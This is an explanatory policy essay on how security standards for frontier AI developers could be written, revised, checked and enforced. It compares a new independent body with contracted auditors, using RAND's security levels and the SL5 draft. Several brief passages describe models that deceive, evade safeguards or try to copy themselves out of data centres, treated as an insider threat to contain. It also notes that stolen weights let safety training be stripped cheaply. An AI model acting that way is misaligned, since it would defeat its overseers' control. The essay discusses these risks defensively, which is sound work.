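# Who should set and enforce security standards for AI developers: a new independent body or existing contractors

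## The decision and the four tasks it covers

Foreign states and criminals want to steal from AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Developers therefore need security rules, and someone has to write the rules, revise them often as models and attacks change, check whether developers follow them, and act when they do not. A new independent organisation could do this work, or existing security firms, auditors and research institutes could do it under contract. The choice became practical in 2026, when the industry planned its own standards body and six companies joined a White House accord under which they are to hire external auditors.

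A security standard is a written set of requirements that someone can check a developer against, whereas a best practice is a measure that informed practitioners recommend but nobody has to follow.

### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. They are the focus of the research organisation RAND's main study of the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). It explains that the weights hold everything that is expensive to produce in a model, while a stolen copy is cheap to use. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

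Someone who steals a model's weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) describes how his research group, Palisade Research, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022.

The weights of frontier models filled terabytes of storage by 2024, so a developer can slow their theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take about 285 years, and more than 28 years even if a thief needed only a tenth of it.

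A cap on outgoing data does little to protect research secrets, the methods by which a developer gets better models out of the same hardware. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. This knowledge is held in code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, and it can leak through a conference talk or a conversation over dinner. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, notes that a secret can be as short as a couple of lines of code.

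Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it, so secrecy often matters little, and the greater worry is that an attacker will insert material that corrupts the model. User data, meaning what customers type and upload, can expose the customers themselves. As an example of what a state can do with personal records, Ladish cites the Chinese state hackers who took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office. They could then identify CIA officers posing as diplomats, because those officers' names were missing from the files.

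### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them security staff at AI developers and in government, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a matching security level for each. The table gives an example attacker for each level and a measure that RAND introduces at that level.

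| Level | Whom it should stop | A concrete attacker | A measure that enters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist who fires known exploits at thousands of addresses | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | A ransomware gang that sends everyone the same phishing message | An accredited outside organisation tests the defences |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | The hacking group Lapsus$, or a disgruntled employee | At least two people approve changes to sensitive code |
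| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services | An intelligence agency with 399 more urgent targets | Hardware limits the outflow of data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | An agency whose government wants this developer's weights above almost anything else | The weights sit on a completely isolated network |

Lapsus$ shows how modest an SL3 attacker can look. Ladish says it is only a slight exaggeration to call the group teenagers. In 2022 they tricked their way into the chip designer Nvidia and stole source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords, without using any previously unknown software flaws. For SL5, the top of the scale, the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an operation equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Ladish's nearest historical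 case is the F-35 fighter. China obtained much of the design by breaking into the less secure companies in the supply chain, although the US government had every reason to guard it.

RAND says that the benchmarks for its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024 and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. A standard-setter, the organisation that writes and revises a standard, could therefore adopt the lower levels with little argument. Who sets the standard matters most at the upper levels, where the standard-setter would have to choose between experts who disagree.

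Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added five levels for research secrets to match those for weights. A developer may reasonably aim at different levels for the two. The main tool for protecting secrets is compartmentalisation, where few people know the whole of anything. It limits researchers' daily freedom more than a locked server does.

### Keeping thieves out and keeping models in

People in this debate use "security" to mean two things. One is stopping outsiders and disloyal staff from stealing what the developer owns. The other is stopping a model from accessing systems without permission or copying itself out of the data centre.

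Both RAND reports are about theft and leakage, as was Anthropic's own security standard, ASL-3. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), ASL-3 covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes with many targets, but not states using novel attacks. Thiergart's talk covers both theft and containment. She wants developers to treat capable models as a new type of insider threat, and although she believes that nobody can contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, she argues that strong containment gains time. The draft SL5 standard also names misaligned models, those whose aims differ from their developer's, as an insider threat, but leaves specific measures against them to later versions.

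They expect the defences to overlap substantially, and for some measures they clearly do. A hard cap on outgoing data works the same way against a foreign agent, a bribed engineer and a model that tries to export itself. But a thief must first gain access, while a model at work already has whatever access its task requires. A developer could therefore meet a standard written only against theft and still let a model under test reach the open internet. Any proposal for a standard-setter has to state which aim it covers, because guarding against the model itself requires assessors who understand model behaviour as well as network security.

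### Why a developer left alone may protect too little

Developers have reasons to guard their weights, which are very valuable property. But they pay the whole cost of protection, while much of the damage from a theft falls on others, such as the victims of an attack carried out with the stolen model.

A security measure can be worth its cost to society but not to the developer who would pay for it. Suppose a measure costs *c* and lowers the probability of theft by *d*, and a theft would cost the developer *L* and everyone else *H*. The measure is worth its cost to the developer if *c* < *dL*, and to society if *c* < *d*(*L* + *H*). As an invented example, suppose a measure costs $500 million and cuts the probability of theft by one percentage point, and a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. The developer declines the measure because it would reduce its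 own expected loss by only $100 million, even though it would reduce society's total expected loss by $1 billion.

Competition makes this worse, because a company that paid for SL5 would fall behind rivals that did not. Ladish guesses that SL5 would consume about a third of an AI company's total budget. He says this figure is poorly calibrated, but the argument holds for any large cost that only careful companies bear. He also cites RAND's view that the necessary research might take five years. He expects ordinary incentives to get developers to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but no further.

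RAND adds that when the consequences reach beyond the company, "an idiosyncratic view of one security team" can affect far more people than the company's owners. Outsiders then have reason to ask how the team reached its view.

Developers may still cover the basics, since their own potential losses from a breach justify a good deal of spending. Who should address the remaining gap is a separate question. A shared requirement would remove part of the competitive penalty only if it bound every developer, because then all of them would carry a similar cost.

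There is little public evidence of how large the gap is in practice. In February 2024, Ladish offered an "informed guess" that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. In a talk published on 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that some remained much lower. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group behind the draft standard, so she has unusual contact with developers' security staff but also a cause to promote. Both estimates are personal impressions rather than measurements, so they are weak evidence of a trend, and both predate the models and security programmes of 2026. Developers do not publish their levels, as Thiergart points out, so outsiders cannot check her estimate.

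### Four tasks, followed through one rule

The four tasks are writing the standard, revising it, checking compliance and enforcing it. A rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights illustrates what each task involves.

Versions of this rule already exist, with different degrees of force. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy, and that no more than 20 people be able to make one. Anthropic requires multi-party authorization on the systems where it develops and deploys frontier models, according to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). The draft SL5 standard takes its dual-authorization control from the security catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, which leaves each organisation to specify the actions that need two approvals. Thiergart and colleagues direct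 developers to include operations on protected models and their encryption keys, and they want at least one person from the most thoroughly vetted group to take part in any operation on the weights. A developer can enforce dual authorization by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

*Writing* the rule means deciding what its words cover. The writer must decide, for example, whether "copy" includes a nightly backup or a compressed version. RAND warns that a model can perform decently with each weight reduced to four bits, and that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. A rule about "the full weights" would miss both cases. The writer must also decide whether a manager and a subordinate count as two independent people.

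*Revising* means updating such a decision when it goes out of date. Suppose researchers find that a tenth of the weights is enough for an attacker. Someone has to notice the finding, change the threshold, and set a deadline for developers to comply. Acting slowly leaves a known vulnerability open, but acting too quickly may force developers to rebuild systems because of a finding that turns out to be wrong.

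*Checking* is the job of an assessor, the person or firm that examines a developer against the standard. For this rule, the assessor would compare the copies that exist with the approvals on record, then try to make a copy alone. Reading the policy document would not be enough. In its advice on two-person approval of code changes, RAND specifically warns about bypasses, such as a "force submit" feature or direct access to files outside the usual tools. The same kind of bypass would defeat approval of copies. To look for one, the assessor needs access to some of the developer's most sensitive systems.

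*Enforcing* means responding when the assessor finds a breach, such as three copies with one approval each. The developer might get thirty days to repair the system. It might also lose a certificate, or have to report the breach to a government agency, pay a fine or suspend work on the model. Which of these can happen depends on the power behind the standard. A firm under contract can usually write a report and, at most, withdraw from the contract.

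One organisation may do several of these tasks. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress established through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines auditors for misconduct. It oversees the auditors, who examine the companies, so there are two layers of checking. At the other extreme is a developer that works only under its own policy. In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic set the requirement and wrote that "we will evaluate whether the measures we have implemented" meet it.

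### The two options in pure form

The first option is to create a new body that is independent of the developers and employs its own experts. It would write one standard for all developers, keep it current, send its own assessors and impose the consequences.

In the second option, developers or a government hire providers, which are existing firms and institutes that do security work under contract. Each provider applies an established standard or its own method, updates it as its business requires, and reports to the client. Enforcement depends on the contract, on how the client and its customers respond to the report, and on any legal consequences the report has.

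Real proposals mix the two options, but considering them separately makes it clear what supporters of each must explain. Supporters of a new body must explain where its experts and authority would come from, while supporters of contracting must explain why two providers would hold two developers to the same requirement and what would happen after a bad report.

### Two proposals from 2021

Earlier versions of both ideas, aimed at keeping thieves out, appeared on the discussion forums of the AI safety community and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

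On 6 August 2021, Nathan Young asked on the Effective Altruism Forum which projects could grow to spend $100 million a year. The effective altruism community calls projects of this scale "megaprojects", according to the Forum's *Megaprojects* page. One answer proposed spending that sum each year on acceptable information security, by paying about ten world-class experts and giving them whatever they needed to build secure infrastructure for the community and for developers such as Anthropic. A supporter wanted to go further by building an open, secure computer system from the processor upwards. He estimated that this would take ten designers each for hardware, the operating system and compilers, at $500,000 a year per person, plus fifty other people at $300,000 each. That comes to $30 million a year, so $100 million would last about three years.

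Other replies were more skeptical. One participant doubted that a perfect operating system helps much when people run insecure applications on it, and preferred doing ordinary things very well, such as watching network traffic and training staff against phishing. He also noted that staff on classified projects give up their own computers, their usual software and the internet. Another asked why giant firms had not already built such a system if it was worth so much. A third reported that acquaintances in information security all seemed to agree that no feasible amount of spending would protect a network against a determined attempt by an advanced government. If they were right, the $100 million would have bought protection only against less capable attackers.

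In November, Nuño Sempere (2021) recommended hiring an existing firm in *Latacora might be of interest to some AI Safety organizations*. Latacora joins a client's engineering team, sets up and runs its security practice, and later helps the client hire its own staff. Sempere, who had no tie to Latacora, argued that an organisation without security expertise cannot easily recognise a good security hire, and that the firm would solve this problem by providing a ready-made team.

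Commenters disagreed over who needed outside security help. One said that DeepMind could call on Google's security staff, the best that money can buy. Someone replied that experts inside the team give more protection than experts on call after a breach, though someone in the same thread conceded that an internal Google service could do anything Latacora could. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research nonprofit, the suggested benefit was fewer secrecy rules, since the rules already got in the way of its work and professionals might tell it which ones to drop.

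Both proposals assumed that the organisations wanted better security but lacked the people to provide it. Neither gave anyone the job of checking or penalising developers, so neither addressed the incentive problem that Ladish described in 2024. A commenter in the Latacora thread even thought it was an advantage that AI safety organisations had no security certifications to satisfy, because the firm could then focus on its job.

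## How a security standard for AI is written and kept current

A security standard consists of controls, which are single safeguards such as encryption on a particular cable or a second lock on a door. The standard-setter has to word each control precisely enough for an assessor to tell whether it is missing, whereas a best practice can be vaguer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices, for example, recommends encrypting data in transit with version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. This is a best practice, and the Forum, an industry association of AI developers, notes that its recommendations "may not apply to all firms in all situations".

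The matching control in SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, is SC-8(1), which requires cryptography that prevents disclosure, detects changes, or both, as each organisation chooses. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues choose both. They also tell developers to place at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Each device needs a cryptographic module that has passed Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for such modules. An assessor can check these requirements by counting the devices and looking up their certificates.

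The SL5 standard is precisely worded, but it is still a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and developers are free to ignore it.

### Who is writing the standards

General security standards already exist, and large technology companies follow many of them. The main international one, ISO/IEC 27001, covers how an organisation runs its security programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares several such standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concludes that their writers did not have AI training in mind. Ordinary data centres inspect traffic as it enters and leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips inside it, where there is often nowhere to inspect it. The standards also leave a gap around checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that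 a developer saves during training so that it can restart after a failure.

The Foundation recommended adapting the old standards with overlays, since many of their controls still apply. An overlay keeps the wording of an existing catalogue, fills in the values it leaves blank and adds guidance for a particular setting. Thiergart and colleagues took this approach with NIST's SP 800-53. They reproduce the wording of each control and put their own values and guidance underneath, so a security team that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

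The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, belongs to a US nonprofit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a small staff that convenes security engineers from AI developers, national security specialists, chip providers and data centre operators. By March 2026 about 100 people were working on the technical side. The contributors acknowledged in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though being listed does not imply endorsement. The task force therefore has knowledge that few outsiders have, but some of the people shaping the standard work for companies that would have to pay to meet it.

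The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Later versions are to add the rest, starting from the US Defense Department's requirements for classified cloud systems. The draft lets a developer's own chief security officer certify that a facility meets the building rules, but lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance.

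RAND has been working on a standard for a lower level, SL3. Jair Aguirre of RAND was due to present it on 22 July 2026, according to a NIST workshop programme (2026). An SL3 standard could affect practice sooner than one for SL5, because its requirements are much closer to what developers already do. In the same session, Thiergart was due to speak about SL5, and Yang Guo and Bennett Tomlinson of NIST about the agency's own work. Tomlinson works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that deals with advanced AI.

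NIST published that work five days later as draft SP 800-239. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay, and looks for threats that the overlay misses. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, its power and cooling, its suppliers and its staff to a related project, so it omits much of what the SL5 draft covers. The analysis is meant as groundwork for guidelines that NIST has yet to write, and companies may use it voluntarily. NIST is also drafting voluntary overlays for AI systems more generally, one use case at a time.

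The Frontier Model Forum's brief is the first of a series. The Forum aims to document consensus, drawing on its member companies' publications and on discussions with their security experts. This method suits practices the members already share better than it suits the upper security levels, where RAND's experts disagreed and the measures cost the most. Such material could feed into the standard for AI data centres that IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes, which would develop in phases with current best practice as the baseline.

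### One control in full: the cap on outgoing data

Control SC-7(10) in the NIST catalogue, "Prevent Exfiltration", requires an organisation to stop data from leaving without permission and to test its defences at an interval it chooses. Software that watches for suspicious traffic could arguably satisfy this wording.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for much more. Their design puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. That network contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and the machines that have to read them. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits outgoing data, even if an intruder evades every alarm.

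The size of the cap follows from simple arithmetic. Let *S* be the size of the weights, *f* the fraction that a thief needs and *T* the time that the theft should take at least. The cap *B* is then

*B* = *fS* / *T*

Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, a thief needs only a quarter of it, and the developer wants theft to take at least five years. Outgoing data must then be capped at about 11.4 megabytes an hour. If a token takes up about four bytes, the cap allows roughly 800 tokens a second. That is enough to supply about 150 people with text at reading speed, but not enough to run a public chatbot.

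The control therefore works only if the model is far larger than the output that has to leave, and the draft tells developers to find other controls otherwise. The draft also suggests ways to save capacity. A developer can move systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer. It can also have the protected model send out only the plan for an experiment and let less capable models outside run it.

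These rules are very restrictive for a company that trains one model across several sites. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out training across sites. They speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical media, and they ask readers for better ideas.

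No figure is set for the cap and no interval for the tests, which leaves developers to write those parts of the standard. Each developer sets the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that theft is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". One developer could choose a time scale of ten years and another ten weeks. An assessor could confirm that each keeps to its own number, but could not use the standard to show that ten weeks is too short.

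### How a text gets revised

A control can become outdated when someone breaks in by a route the standard-setter overlooked, a chip maker releases a better safeguard, or researchers learn something new about models. If researchers found that a thief needed only a tenth of the weights, *f* in the example would fall from 0.25 to 0.1, and the cap would fall from 11.4 to about 4.6 megabytes an hour. A standard-setter may also reopen the standard for revision on a fixed date.

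NIST accepts comments from anyone by email, and Guo and Tomlinson gave the public 60 days, until 25 September 2026, to respond to their draft. Those comments are subject to release under the US Freedom of Information Act, so a developer that learned of a weakness through its own breach would have good reason not to mention the weakness. The SL5 Task Force also invites suggestions by email from developers, agencies, data centre operators and researchers. It expects to change version 0.1 significantly but has set no timetable.

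A revised standard takes time to write, and companies then need time to adopt it. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind ISO/IEC 27001, published editions in 2005, 2013 and 2022, and companies with certificates had until October 2025 to move to the latest one. A company could therefore still hold a valid certificate under the 2013 text for three years after the new edition appeared. This delay matters less because much of ISO/IEC 27001 tells a company how to assess its risks and choose its controls, and that advice goes out of date more slowly than a rule that fixes the speed of a data link.

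In *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security*, a proposal written for the Non-Trivial fellowship and published in 2024, Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies went to the other extreme. They wanted to update the standard twice a year because they expected attackers to improve as fast as models do. They added emergency updates for when attackers exploit an unknown flaw, and suggested keeping some changes unpublished while companies made repairs. The proposal would also adopt strict practices early and remove those that turned out not to work. They thought NIST and ISO were poorly suited to such quick work but might formalise the practices later. Nobody has tried the scheme on AI developers, so it is mainly useful as a benchmark for speed.

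### The lag in numbers

One way to judge these timetables is by how much attackers' tools improve before a new text arrives. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. If the doubling time is *d*, the length grows over a period *t* by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). The table shows this factor for a doubling time of 4.7 months and, because newer models have since exceeded that trend, for an assumed 4 months.

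| Age of the rule | Growth if length doubles every 4.7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 18 months | 14-fold | 23-fold |
| 36 months | about 200-fold | about 510-fold |

If models can do an hour of an expert's work when the standard-setter finishes the text, then at the slower doubling time they could do a little under two and a half hours of work after six months and five weeks of full-time work after three years.

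The middle row accounts for the time developers need to comply. If a standard-setter revises every six months but gives developers a year to adopt each change, the rule in force can be 18 months old before its replacement takes effect. A 14-fold increase is still far better than a 200-fold one, but the delay removes much of the benefit of revising twice a year, so a commitment to revise quickly also needs a deadline for adoption.

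Task length is only a rough guide to the threat. A model that can complete tasks 200 times longer will not steal 200 times as much. A test task may have no defender to notice the attack and respond, while a real developer has a security team, which can use the same models to find and fix the developer's weaknesses. Stealing weights may also require bribing an employee or getting into a building, which are not cyber tasks.

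The growth also helps a small criminal gang more than a state agency of the kind SL5 is meant to stop, because the agency already has plenty of skilled staff and gains less from automation. The lower levels may therefore be the first to offer less protection than they did in 2024, once a gang with a good model can do work that used to take a state agency.

Controls also go out of date at different speeds. A deadline for patching software can become too generous within months if models get faster at finding and exploiting flaws. The cap on outgoing data does not depend on the intruder's skill. It needs changing when someone learns to do more with only part of a model, or when the developer starts training models of a different size. A single revision cycle for the whole standard would be too slow for patching or more frequent than the cap needs.

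### What fast revision costs

Developers cannot rebuild a data centre twice a year. The SL5 draft asks for secure areas with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, almost no windows, and radio shielding that builders should install during construction. It also asks for AI chips that keep the host computer out of their protected memory without relying on the host's software. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host processor for this protection. Chip designers have to include such features before a design goes to the factory, and developing them takes years. A developer that ordered chips under a spring edition could not sensibly order new ones in autumn. If it expected the rules to change again soon, it might delay ordering.

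Assessors need a stable text because they have to train staff, write test procedures and reach a finding that refers to a particular edition. If a new edition took effect every six months and an assessment took four, an assessor who started on the day an edition took effect would finish two months before the next one. Customers and officials would also struggle to compare two developers whose certificates referred to different editions.

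Frequent revision also gives developers more chances to argue for weaker rules. They can afford to send people to every meeting, which a volunteer researcher or a small security firm probably cannot.

These costs do not justify a nine-year gap like the one between the last two editions of ISO/IEC 27001. They come mostly from requirements that involve construction, chips or other equipment with long lead times. A new patching deadline, or a new list of people who may approve copying the weights, costs far less to adopt.

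### Stable goals and replaceable annexes

Because of this difference, a standard-setter can put goals in a main text that rarely changes, and numbers and techniques in annexes that it can replace separately. For the cap on outgoing data, the main text might require that taking a usable copy of the weights over the network would need at least five years. An annex would give the current value of *f* and the formula for the cap. If researchers showed that a smaller fraction was enough for a usable copy, the standard-setter would update *f* without changing the goal.

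The deadline could then depend on the work involved. Developers might have weeks to change a setting and a year to replace a device. A new rule about walls might apply only to buildings they had not yet started. An assessor would record the edition of the main text and the date of each annex.

The SL5 overlay already works somewhat like this, since Thiergart and colleagues can change its values without changing NIST's wording. One control requires developers to screen outside data for material meant to corrupt a model. Because Thiergart and colleagues regard reliable detection as an unsolved research problem, they also have developers record which version of the detector screened which data. Developers can then rescan the old data when a much better detector arrives.

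Annexes do not remove the conflict entirely. The SL5 cap relies on hardware so that an intruder cannot easily turn it off. If staff can lower the limit remotely in a day, an intruder with their access might be able to raise it. But if staff have to replace the equipment, even a small change to *f* requires a new purchase. The standard-setter has to decide how adjustable the device should be before it can promise quick updates.

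A short annex can also have large effects. The SL5 draft notes that only government and its contractors have access to higher-grade encryption devices. If a reviser replaced FIPS 140-3 Level 3 with that grade, the one-line change would exclude every developer without government cooperation. Whoever edits the annexes therefore has much of the power over the standard, so the rules on voting, comment and conflicts of interest should cover the annexes as well as the main text.

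### Who can hear about every incident

The people who revise a standard learn most from real attacks, including failed ones. Costafreda-Fu and colleagues wanted developers to share details of both successful and failed attacks confidentially with policymakers. If one developer discovers that an intruder got around its cap, the others need the fix before the same intruder attacks them.

A contractor hears about incidents at its clients, but if it works for two of six developers, it may learn nothing about incidents at the other four. Its contracts may also forbid it to pass on what a client tells it. It can still use a client's bad experience to improve its general advice, as security firms often do. But it would have to decide how much to reveal without identifying the client, and it has a commercial reason to keep some of what it knows for paying customers.

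A standing body could collect reports from every developer, but only if they had to report or trusted it enough to do so. Security staff from several developers take part in the SL5 Task Force, for example, but the task force cannot require any of them to report on a breach. A new body with no more authority would learn only what its members chose to tell it.

A third party could also gather intelligence about threats. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre through which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange such intelligence. If every developer took part and the centre passed its findings to whoever revised the standard, a contractor could be as well informed as a standing body. Without such a centre, a body to which every developer must report would be better informed than a contractor,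 because it could discover that two developers had suffered the same attack.

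## The forms a new body could take

A new body's power over developers would depend on who founds, funds and governs it, and on whether a government backs it. The table compares four forms.

| Form | Who founds it | Who pays | Who governs | What it may compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity-funded institute | Researchers or donors | Foundations and private donors | Its own trustees | Nothing, since developers take part only if they wish |
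| Industry consortium | The developers | Its members | Members' representatives, perhaps with some outsiders | Only what members accept when they join |
| Self-regulatory organisation under a government agency | Industry, with the government's approval | Mostly the industry | A board that the agency supervises | Its own rules, on every firm that the law requires to join |
| Public agency | The legislature or the government | Taxpayers, or fees set by law | Officials who answer to the government | Whatever the law allows, such as inspections, fines or a ban on release |

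The SL5 Task Force resembles the institute, since it belongs to a nonprofit and has no power over developers. The Frontier Model Forum is a consortium. The usual example of a self-regulatory organisation is FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that polices US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). People in this debate usually cite the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and airlines, as an example of a public agency.

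Suppose an assessor finds three copies of a model's weights with only one approval each, and the developer refuses to fix the problem. An institute could end its work with the developer and, if their agreement allowed, publish what it found. A consortium could expel the developer, but the developer could keep selling its models. A self-regulatory organisation could fine the developer, which could not avoid the fine by resigning if the law required membership to do business. A public agency could order the developer to stop using the weights until it fixed the problem, if Congress had granted the agency that power.

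A body can also change form. A consortium becomes a self-regulatory organisation when the government starts to supervise it and requires firms to join. The body in the best-known proposal of 2026 would have changed in this way.

### An industry-funded body with federal oversight

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a standards body modelled on FINRA. A month earlier, with no such body in place, the US government had issued an export-control order that froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a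 bit of a wake-up call".

Most of the money would come from industry, which would give the companies some leverage over the body that tests them. Hassabis says the body would need substantial funding to attract leading technical staff and pay for the computing power that large tests need. In the interview, he described a board with a majority of independent members, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would hold the other seats.

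The body would first choose benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", and its developer would share it with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Hassabis expects developers to like the designation, because being tested would show that they matter.

The tests would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests. Developers would have a say in the first tests, but the body should later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter to begin with. That is faster than any schedule for security rules described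 so far, but feasible because a developer does not have to rebuild anything when a test question changes.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier-class model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Until then, a developer could ignore a bad result or decline to share the model at all. Hassabis does not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough, or by what measure. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

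TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with its direction but had argued in June for a federal agency like the FAA, with statutory power to block unsafe models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to set the terms. Hassabis and Amodei disagreed mainly over who should hold the authority.

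In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that Hassabis would test whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". Soares is right about the voluntary phase. In the mandatory phase, the developer could not sell a dangerous model in the United States, but could still keep it and use it internally. The developer would then hold weights worth stealing that no outsider had any further duty to examine.

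TechCentral notes that Hassabis wants the rules to cover models from every country but does not explain how a US-based body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. A ban on sales in the United States would have little effect on a developer that sells mainly elsewhere.

The plan includes very little about protecting weights and data. Hassabis writes that the leading developers should "be encouraged to adopt best practices", such as strong internal cybersecurity and vetting key staff. Nobody would check these measures, so a model could pass every test while its weights were stored on a poorly guarded server.

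In July, Hassabis asked for a federally supervised body, which he hoped would be working before the end of 2026. In August he gave up running Google's AI work and said he would spend more time on policy, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports. On 4 December, King Charles presented a set of principles to AI companies in London, and Hassabis was the most prominent technology figure behind them. The principles say that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but they are not meant to shape a system of regulation. The body Hassabis had asked for had still not been set up.

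### The White House plan

Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to the version in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and the president had not yet seen it. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the plan could still change.

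The plan was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms, which wanted protection from AI models that can hack, and AI developers, which wanted predictable treatment after the improvised restrictions of June. Both industries would have helped to set the safety standards. Officials sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones and set off a fall in AI-related shares. But David Sacks, an outside adviser to the president, responded to the model by saying that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

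Bloomberg's sources left the most important questions open, including what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice to supervise AI developers because its authority covers securities markets, and OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held, although both were considering going public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued on 23 July that such design choices would determine whether the regulator worked.

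A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Li Jia's Chinese summary of the same events, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts may be true, since officials who disliked the order could cite the opposition of two powerful companies. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

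The administration has since pursued its voluntary accord with six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, an arrangement much closer to contracting than to a new regulator. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December 2026 to set deadlines. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

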